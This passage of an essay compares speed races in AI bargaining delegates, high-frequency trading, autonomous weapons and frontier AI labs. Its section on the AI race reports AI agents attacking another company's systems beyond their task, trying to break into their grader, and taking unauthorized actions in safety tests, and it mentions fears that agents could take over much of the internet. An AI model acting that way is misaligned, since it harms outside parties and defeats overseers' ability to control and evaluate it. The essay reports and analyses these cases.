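In the simulated market, speed matters because the customer's delegate doesn't wait for other offers. A customer who loses out because of this could tell the delegate to wait a minute and then compare the offers that have arrived.

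Stronger models seem able to make the comparison. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, each given twice with the hotels in a different order. Five small models took the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to differences between the hotels, though some only weakly. However, the models saw all the options together and never had to decide whether to wait for another.

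Bansal and his co-authors found a similar contrast. The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on their strongest models' choices, but these models still tended to choose the first offer to arrive. Delegates may therefore be stopping their search too early, which an instruction to wait could fix. Neither study reports testing such an instruction.

Training may also help. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's delegate faces three buyers who all open with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, regardless of budget. In one example, the untrained delegate bargained only with the buyer who had bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and captured 1.5% of the available gain. It missed another buyer with a budget of $40.11. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, the delegate asked all three buyers for $34.99 before concentrating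 on one. It then pushed that buyer up to $32.50 and captured 84.7% of the gain. The untrained delegate chose the highest opening bid rather than the earliest, so this is only indirect evidence about speed.

Acting first can also influence the price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), delegates on both sides of a market posted offers to buy or sell. The first offer pulled the other side's opening offers towards it, even though those delegates were free to ignore it. A fast seller might therefore start the bargaining high. But first offers varied widely between runs, and a delegate that makes a poor one could move the price against itself.

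### Strength, patience and computation

When two delegates bargain only with each other, neither has a rival to beat, but delay can still be costly. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 such negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how strong demand would be bargained with a seller who didn't, over a quantity and a total payment. In the main experiments, each extra round reduced the value of the deal:

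value of a deal = profit × δ^(round − 1)

Here δ stands for patience. A profit of 100 agreed in the third round is worth 81 with a δ of 0.9 and 49 with a δ of 0.7. The delegates took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, and they lost 21% to 34% of the gain available from trade to the delay.

The strongest models took longer to agree than the weakest (3.25 rounds compared with 2.75), but before counting delay they captured more of the possible gain (98.9% compared with 91.0%). The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

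Model strength had less effect on how the two sides divided the gain. The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each delegate accounted for 90% of the variation they could explain. Principals can set a delegate's patience higher or lower than their own. When a seller's true δ was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if their instructions gave a more patient 0.9. However, both sides knew the stated patience, which real negotiators often don't.

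Delegates may also fail to use a time advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. Most models did not respond to these differences, and sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices. Liang and Xu may have found a larger effect because they specified their delegates' patience as a number in a formula.

A real market gives clearer evidence about the effect of model strength. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which its Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking for approval. In parallel trials, Anthropic gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling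 the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The software called on the models in random order, so answering quickly could not have produced this advantage.

The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who were represented by both models across the mixed trials, 11 preferred the results from Haiku. People who can't tell that a better delegate earns them more have little reason to pay for one, which would slow an arms race among consumers, but a company that makes thousands of purchases could measure the difference.

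Liang and Xu also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. More reasoning raised the value of deals after counting delay, but made no significant difference before counting it. The extra reasoning therefore seems to have helped mainly by changing how long the bargaining took. But they measured delay in rounds, not seconds, so a model that takes ten times as long to think counts as equally fast if it finishes in the same number of rounds. In a market where the first offer wins, that model might lose the customer.

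The market's rules may matter more than any of this. Aldridge cites an experiment by Gode and Sunder (1993) in which computer traders that bid at random, but were barred from trading at a loss, captured nearly as much of the possible gain as human traders did. Skill may have mattered more in Liang and Xu's study because their delegates could deal only with each other, while Gode and Sunder's market had many buyers and sellers.

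These bargaining experiments show an advantage for stronger models, and sometimes for patient ones, but they don't show a race. They also provide little evidence about deployed systems, such as the AI agents from Pactum that Walmart already uses to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and human checks that surround such systems, and they don't report whether a supplier that answers faster gets better terms.

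### Why large models are too slow for trading races

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If a model has 8 billion parameters of one byte each and its chip reads 8 trillion bytes a second, reading the parameters once takes a millisecond. That is about 13 times the winner's average lead in the London races and about 12,000 times the 84-nanosecond response that Eurex reported in 2018. A larger model, or one that reasons for several hundred tokens before it acts, takes far longer.

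A smaller model responds faster, and so does one that stores each parameter with fewer bits, because the chip has less data to read. Both changes can make the answers worse. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) examines this trade-off between speed and quality in two settings where a good move is useless if it comes too late: a simulated high-frequency trading system and the video game Street Fighter.

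In Karzand and Varshney's trading game, a trader whose chance of a mistake is p earns (1 − 2p)V on average. Suppose a small model is wrong 40% of the time and a large one 10%. The small model earns an average of 0.2V from each opportunity. The large model earns 0.8V, but only from opportunities that are still there when it finishes. It therefore earns more than the small model only if more than a quarter of opportunities last that long, and in a microsecond race almost none do.

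Firms could still use a large model indirectly. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, describes two ways to do so. Firms could train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, or use a two-stage system, in which a fast model makes routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model.

A model used in a race might be as simple as a weighted sum of the latest price change in Chicago and the number of shares waiting on each side of the order book. A firm could fit the weights overnight on powerful computers and load them into the configurable chips it already uses for its fastest decisions. The fitting can take hours without slowing trades, because the chips only apply the finished weights.

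None of the studies described here shows which models trading firms use, what they spend on them, or how often a better model wins a race. Without that information, it is impossible to tell how much of the arms race in trading is now about AI.

### From speed to prediction

An algorithm that predicts a trade can act before any cable or radio link could deliver news of it. By 2012, prices in New Jersey were already responding to some Chicago trades before light could have carried the news, and one explanation is that algorithms had predicted those trades. So prediction was probably part of the speed race well before large language models.

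Like the analyst with her shipping records, a firm with a forecast that nobody else has doesn't need to race. But if rival firms train similar models on the same data, they will often reach the same forecast at nearly the same time. They then still have to race to act on it, but the race happens earlier than before. Some of their spending might move from radio towers to chips and data without the total falling. MacKenzie's account from March 2026, in which firms still compete over nanoseconds, suggests that better prediction has not replaced speed.

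Cryptocurrency exchanges provide some evidence on how automated trading changes over time. In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) looked for trades that convert one currency into another through a third because the rate is better. Suppose one bitcoin buys either 30 ether or 582,012 dogecoin. If each dogecoin buys 0.00005155 ether, going through dogecoin yields about 30.003 ether. They found about 402 million likely cases on the exchange Binance between 2017 and 2023, which earned a total of $31.2 million after fees, or about 8 cents each.

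Over the years, the time between the two trades in each case fell to 10 milliseconds or less. Nemmi and colleagues think increased competition is the likely reason. The price gaps also shrank, which reduced the profit per case. In Budish's S&P 500 data, by contrast, the profit per opportunity stayed about the same while traders got faster. Speed alone may not explain the smaller gaps, since cryptocurrency markets were also maturing.

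This looks like a race, but the evidence is indirect. The exchanges' public data don't identify traders, so Nemmi and his co-authors had to infer which trades belonged together from their timing and size. They measured the time between two trades by the same trader, not the time between a winner and a loser. The data also leave out failed attempts and spending on equipment, so they aren't enough to confirm an arms race, and they don't show that any of the programs used AI.

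Prediction markets may be another place where automated traders race. A contract there might pay a dollar if a certain candidate wins an election. Once the result is public, any offer to sell the winning contract for less than a dollar is stale, and a fast program can snipe it. None of the studies described here measures how often this happens or who profits. Profits alone would not show that a program was sniping, because it can also make money by forecasting the result better than other people. To separate the two, researchers would need the failed orders as well as the successful ones, as in the London study.

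## Speed between states whose AI systems may fight

A state can also have an AI delegate, in the form of an autonomous weapon. A 2012 Pentagon directive defines this as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Several writers on military affairs have used high-frequency trading to judge what might happen if two rival countries relied on such weapons. They draw mostly on its accidents and much less on the economics of the speed race.

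### What military writers take from trading

Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, which has a chapter on trading, makes the fullest comparison between the trading and military races. Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He argues that people are too slow to take part in either race, so faulty software can do a great deal of damage before anyone stops it.

In 2012, Knight Capital handled 17% of trading on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. That year, its new software didn't register that orders had gone through, so it kept resending them. In 45 minutes, the software made 4 million trades and lost $460 million, more than the $365 million the firm had. The developers had not built in a way to switch it off.

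In the market-wide Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought the futures and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume doubled from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, for example, the program would sell 1,800 a minute instead of 900. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% before an automatic five-second halt in Chicago let prices recover.

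Scharre asks whether two countries' weapons could start a "flash war" in the same way. Heather Roff, a researcher he interviewed, imagines autonomous weapons patrolling both sides of the India-Pakistan border. If each side's weapons are allowed to escalate in self-defence and are linked to other systems, a single incident could spread very quickly.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, use the crash to argue that programs can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Rival armed forces can't test such interactions in advance. They and Scharre also cite two Amazon booksellers whose programs set the price of a biology textbook based on each other's prices. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first's, so both prices rose by about 27% a day until the book cost $23.7 million.

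The comparison has spread widely. Defense One (2015) discussed the crash alongside a Soviet nuclear false alarm, and both *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) use it to warn about automated war. Michael Horowitz's article *When Speed Kills* (2019) instead draws on classic security studies research and military history, according to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk with the same title.

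These accidents could have happened without a race over microseconds. The booksellers' programs changed their prices once a day, and Knight's engineers had 45 minutes. People had time to notice that something was wrong, but not to understand it or stop it. The accidents show how people can lose control of connected software, which is a separate problem from firms spending as much on speed as the prize is worth.

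### Why both sides would automate

The economics of the speed race apply more directly to the decision to automate. A remotely controlled drone has to wait for a signal to reach its operator, the operator to decide, and the answer to come back. An autonomous drone avoids these delays, so Altmann and Sauer expect militaries to want autonomy for its speed.

In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only in areas where events move faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a rival more willing to delegate these decisions to machines might force the United States to reconsider.

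Suppose two hostile warships meet, and on each an officer needs 60 seconds to check a warning before firing. Software could respond in one second. If only one ship drops the check, it gains 59 seconds on the other. If both drop it, they are level again, as the trading firms were after they all moved their antennas closer to the Chicago data centre. The firms lost only money, but the ships have lost the minute in which an officer could notice that a warning is false.

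A lead in autonomy may not last long either. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy is mostly software, which a rival can copy or steal, and that the civilian market has made many of the necessary parts cheap. The price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, for example, fell from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

This is a prisoner's dilemma only if each side does better by automating regardless of what the other does, which isn't always true. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that fast weapons can also fire on their own side, giving militaries a reason to keep people in the chain of decisions. Horowitz told a seminar that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. If mistakes do enough harm, a country may prefer to keep its officers involved, provided its rival does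 too.

Countries also show little sign so far of spending heavily on this contest. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race.

### When fear of attack leads to attack

The economist Thomas Schelling studied whether two countries that both want peace could still go to war because each fears the other will strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether these fears could reinforce each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compares the two countries to a householder and an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to.

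In his model, peace is worth 1 to each country. A country that attacks while the other waits gains *h*, and the other loses *h*. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Let P be the chance that the rival attacks even though it would be better off at peace, for example by accident. On average, a country then gets:

waiting: (1 − P) × 1 − P × h

attacking: (1 − P) × h

Attacking is better if P, the chance that the rival attacks, is greater than 1 − h. If h is 0.5, the threshold is 50%. When the rival has a 20% chance of attacking, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so the country waits. At 60%, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so it attacks.

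While the danger from each side stays below the limit, each country does best by waiting if it expects the other to wait. Peace can therefore last without a treaty, unlike restraint in the trading firms' prisoner's dilemma. If the danger from either country goes even slightly over the limit, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first expects this and attacks too. Schelling found that calculated fears don't grow gradually in this model. Either both countries are certain to attack, or neither attacks except by accident or irrationally.

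The limit also depends on whether a surprise attack would work. If surprise succeeds with probability Q, and a failed surprise is worth 0 to both sides, the limit becomes 1 − Q × h. With h at 0.8, this gives:

| Chance that a surprise attack succeeds | Waiting is better if the rival's chance of attacking is below |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 100% | 20% |

A weapon that makes surprise easier for both sides makes peace more fragile, even if neither side becomes more aggressive. Altmann and Sauer think swarms of small autonomous weapons could do this, because they are hard to detect and can attack from many directions at once. They would also put fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk. If victory is worth more than peace and surprise always works, the game becomes a true prisoner's dilemma, and both countries attack no matter how small the chance of an accident is.

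Speed can also make accidents more likely. Schelling's example is a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for a plane. For a given budget, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A country that becomes more afraid will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may also accept weaker evidence.

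Here, fears really can build on each other. Suppose each country's chance of attacking by mistake is 2%, plus a fraction *k* of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at:

2% ÷ (1 − k)

The chances settle at 4% if k, the strength of the rival's reaction, is 0.5, and at 20% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, they keep rising. Software that fires on the first alarm could raise both k and the starting 2%.

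### Where war differs from trading

A sniper gains what the owner of a stale quote loses, but both sides can lose in a war, as they do in Schelling's model when both attack. The available profit also limits how much trading firms will waste on speed, while two countries that blunder into a war have no such limit on their losses.

Trading firms also race so often that no single race matters much, whereas a country that loses its radars in the first exchange of fire may not get another chance.

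Acting on a false signal is much more dangerous in war than in trading. In Karzand and Varshney's trading game, a mistake loses only as much as a correct trade earns, so acting is profitable if the signal is right more than half the time. If a wrong action in war did 1,000 times as much harm as a correct one did good, acting would be worthwhile only if fewer than one action in 1,001 was wrong. A military commander may have no way of knowing whether the warning system is that reliable.

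In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at 50–50. He checked with the ground radar operators, who saw nothing, and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the alarm. Altmann and Sauer point out that people could double-check such alarms because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

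Markets also have authorities that can intervene. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled tens of thousands of trades, and regulators introduced rules that pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too fast. No authority can pause a battle, cancel an attack, or collect both sides' moves and process them together, as a batch auction does with orders.

Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that trading was a "great analogy", except that "there's no 'time out' in the military". He still wasn't worried about a flash war, because a very fast missile might take 20 minutes to reach its target. That is about 15 million times the winner's average lead in the London races. Much of war also consists of moving fuel, ammunition and people, where a faster decision saves little time.

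Tousley's objection is a good answer to the idea of a race over microseconds but a weaker one to the fear of an accident, since 45 minutes was not enough to save Knight Capital. He also made an exception for electronic and cyber warfare, where things can go wrong in milliseconds. If a fast cyberattack damaged systems that warn of nuclear attack, the victim might think that missiles were about to follow.

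### When faster defence prevents attacks

Speed can also make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. More than thirty countries have defences that can shoot down incoming rockets and missiles automatically, under human supervision, because people would react too slowly. In the example above, if such defences cut the chance that a surprise attack succeeds from 75% to 25%, the limit rises from 40% to 80%. Schelling argued that it can be in a country's interest to improve its enemy's warning system at its own expense, so that neither side has to fear a surprise attack.

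The case for speed is strongest when a defence can't help an attacker. In 2015 Keith Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told senators that the Defense Department took months to fix weaknesses by hand across its 15,000 separate computer networks. He wanted people "out of the loop". In 2016, DARPA held a contest between fully autonomous cyber defence systems. The winner, Mayhem, could find unknown weaknesses, write repairs and decide when to apply them. Repairing a network threatens nobody, but Mayhem could also write programs to exploit the same weaknesses in a rival's systems.

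Missile defences create a similar problem. A country that strikes first could use them to stop the few missiles its enemy has left. They can therefore make a first strike more attractive, even if the country built them for defence.

Faster machines can also give people more time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, warns that fear of losing a fast conventional war could push a country towards nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that autonomous systems might help countries gain time. If missiles take 20 minutes to arrive and officers need 12 minutes to gather the evidence, leaders have 8 minutes to decide. Software that gathers the same evidence in 2 minutes would give them 18, but they gain nothing if they use the saved time to launch earlier.

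A more reliable way to reduce haste is to ensure that a country can hit back even after a surprise attack, for example with submarines that are hard to find. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack and so would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at every alarm. Such forces work somewhat like a batch auction, because both make a small lead in time nearly worthless.

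In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that countries confident in their ability to strike back are less likely to automate nuclear decisions dangerously. The Soviet Perimeter system shows what less confident countries might do. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders.

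AI could make countries less confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. Horowitz describes how drones could track mobile missile launchers and how sensors at narrow points in the ocean could detect submarines. A country that feared losing these forces might prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack.

### Policies on human control

Governments have committed most clearly to human control in the case of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack loses little by keeping this commitment, even if its rival breaks it.

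The promises about non-nuclear weapons are looser. The 2012 Pentagon directive did not ban autonomous weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which Horowitz describes as a start on shared norms. Yet the pressure to be fast is strongest in conventional and cyber warfare. A fast conventional war could also leave a president very little time to think, even if the president still controls the nuclear weapons.

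Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when people overestimate a new system and stop checking it for errors. Early-warning software is a particular concern because there have been too few nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. If people instead trust a system too little, they may miss a chance to make warnings more accurate. He also sees reasons for optimism, since militaries test their systems strictly and leaders don't want to lose control over escalation.

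Public evidence about what militaries have automated is scarce. In March 2026 Horowitz wrote that there was, at best, early evidence on how they would use newer AI in their nuclear systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites tests by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which AI models often recommended pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation without a clear strategic reason. In Schelling's model, a delegate like that would increase the chance of an attack its own country didn't want. But the tests used planning scenarios, so they don't show what armed forces have deployed or how officers would respond to such advice.

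Altmann and Sauer want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons. By April 2017, 19 governments had called for a ban. A ban would be hard to enforce, because a remotely controlled weapon can look identical to an autonomous one. The commitments between AI delegates described earlier depend on rivals being able to inspect each other's programs, but no state is likely to let a rival read its weapons' software. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest that weapons securely record the data they exchange with their operators, so that an international body could examine the records after a suspected violation.

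Horowitz proposes a more modest agreement, modelled on the Cold War deal between the US and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. Countries would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. This could help a country recognize a rival's malfunction as an accident before deciding whether to shoot back, though it would not make any weapon slower.

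## The race to build AI compared with the race to trade

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also say they are in a race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders in the United States, and Chinese labs such as Moonshot AI are close behind. Like the trading firms, they spend heavily to be slightly ahead of one another for a while. But AI does not fit well with two assumptions of the Budish model, that going faster leaves the prize unchanged and that it costs outsiders only a slightly wider spread.

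### A prize that grows

A better AI model can do work that earlier models couldn't, and customers pay for it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, or about fifteenfold over the two years. By May 2026 it was growing eightfold a year.

Revenue is not profit, and some of the growth comes from more people using AI rather than from better models. Still, a growing prize raises the limit on spending. In the Budish model, a seventh firm stays out because everyone can work out that it would lose money. A lab has to guess how large the prize will become, and the guesses are very high. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Anthropic was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion before its stock market listing. *Skynet With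 A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to the company, reports that Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion from investors in November. If those guesses are too high, labs could spend years investing more than the prize is worth before anyone finds out.

### Leads of a few months

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese labs by more than 6 to 12 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released that month, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker, though a gap on a single index is hard to convert into months.

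Public rankings of AI labs leave out unreleased models, so the labs' real order may differ from the published one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released.

Leads in trading are also short, but coming second is much worse there than in AI. A firm whose order arrives a microsecond late gets nothing from that race. A lab that is six months behind can still sell its model, especially if it charges less. Chinese labs publish many of their models for anyone to download, and these can be up to 30 times cheaper to use than American ones. The condition that the first to act takes most of the prize therefore holds only weakly in the AI race. That could change if a future model were so powerful that its owner no longer had to worry about competitors.

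### What everyone else gains and risks

None of the trading studies found that investors gain from the last few microseconds of speed. Earlier progress in AI could matter a great deal to people outside the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. Amodei sells AI, which is a reason to treat his forecast with caution. But a cure is what Hirshleifer called discovery, and patients benefit if it comes a year sooner. Slowing the AI race therefore risks delaying cures, while slowing the trading race carries no comparable risk.

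Some of the labs' spending does not produce such benefits. If a rival would have released an equally good model two months later, the leader's work gives the public that capability only two months sooner, though it may win the leader thousands of customers. Several labs also train similar models at about the same time, much as trading firms built 17 competing microwave links.

Haste is also more dangerous in AI than in trading. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although this was not part of their task. They also tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

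Tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, Freedom Bunker reports. These results show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but not that the labs' hurry was the cause or that slower development would have prevented it.

### A model in which haste causes disaster

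*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which teams give up safety to gain speed. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

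Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, the effects on its average result are:

gain from winning more often: (d ÷ μ) × s × e

loss from more disasters when it wins: d × (1 ÷ n)

The team stops cutting when the two are equal, which happens at s = μ ÷ (e × n), or at full safety if that number is above 1. With five teams, full enmity and a μ of 2, safety is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for a μ of 2:

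| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely here. So does more information, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety until the team behind has no reason to try to overtake it:

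leader's safety = lead ÷ e

(For some other values, more information or more teams can reduce the danger.)

Suppose that skipping every precaution would save a lab a year. At full enmity, a leader three months ahead would choose a safety level of 0.25, while one nine months ahead would choose 0.75. A larger lead can therefore allow a lab to take more precautions, whereas a lead in trading only changes who makes the money.

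The two models also differ in what the racers lose. In the Budish model, firms waste money on speed, but someone still wins the prize. In the Armstrong model, teams spend no money on the race but may destroy the prize. Adding a team can make that loss more likely. The model does not include harm to people outside the race.

The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real values of μ or e. The model also assumes one final contest, with no customers or regulators, in which safety always slows a lab down. Actual labs release many models and have reputations to protect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which labs copy one another's safety practices. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested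 in the practice, though this is only his own account.

### Does hurrying serve the people who hurry?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported a growing belief in the industry that AI may soon have to slow down, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Grace (2026) disputes the assumption behind this in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that the speed at which many groups are building AI doesn't prove that going fast is the best strategy for each of them. She compares them to cities that each drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can get one. If the horse might be full of enemy soldiers, a city shouldn't want the biggest one just because other cities are bringing horses in.

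A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Two labs are racing to build a powerful AI. If the AI is safe, it is worth 100 to the lab that builds it and 50 to the other lab. If it isn't safe, both get nothing. A careful lab's AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a hurried lab's has a 60% chance. If both labs are careful or both hurry, each is equally likely to finish first, but a lab that hurries beats a careful rival 80% of the time.

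| One lab's average result | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 67.5 | 42 |
| Lab hurries | 57 | 45 |

Each lab does best by doing what it expects the other to do, as in Schelling's model of surprise attack, so two labs that trust each other can both be careful without a binding agreement. If a hurried AI were safe 80% of the time instead of 60%, a lab would get 73 by hurrying against a careful rival. Against a rival that hurried, it would get 60 by hurrying and 50 by being careful. Hurrying would be better whatever the rival did, and the labs would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

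The disagreement between Grace and people who see a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much danger haste adds, which nobody has measured. Grace worries that people use the word "race" to justify imposing large risks on others, and to argue for giving up on coordination on the assumption that rivals will never slow down. Both arguments hold only if hurrying is in the rivals' interest.

Her argument doesn't prove that labs will slow down if hurrying is a mistake. Each lab may think its own AI will be safe and a rival's might not be. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

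### Can a lead compound?

Unlike a trading firm's microwave link, an AI model can help researchers build its successor, which can in turn help build another. If this process, called recursive self-improvement, becomes fast enough, the leading lab might move far ahead of the others.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

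METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other analyses of the test scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4. The tests also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

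Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the acceleration could compound, in which case simply extending the trend leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year. METR saw no major shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

One argument against compounding is that AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, has modelled how work other than coding holds researchers back. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it k times as fast. If the rest of the work goes no faster, the whole project speeds up by:

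1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ k)

If AI makes coding 12 times as fast (k = 12), the project goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would also have to speed up choosing what to try, running experiments and understanding the results.

Faster progress also doesn't always mean a longer lead. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart, and both double their pace when they reach a certain level of AI. The second lab is still three months behind, but the gap between their models doubles because each month now brings twice as much progress. This could matter a great deal if a small difference in ability decides who can attack or defend a computer network. The lead itself would grow only if the second lab couldn't follow the same path, for example because it lacked the chips.

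The public evidence so far shows that AI labs are speeding up, but none has pulled away from the rest. A Google manager said in September that his company was also seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### The calls to slow down

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The letter later passed 1,300 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support international work on tools that could control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They thought the world didn't yet have the means to slow down deliberately, and that no company or country could do it alone.

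Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted labs to slow down in improving their models so that safety work could keep up, and proposed three steps. Each lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. The United States and its allies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

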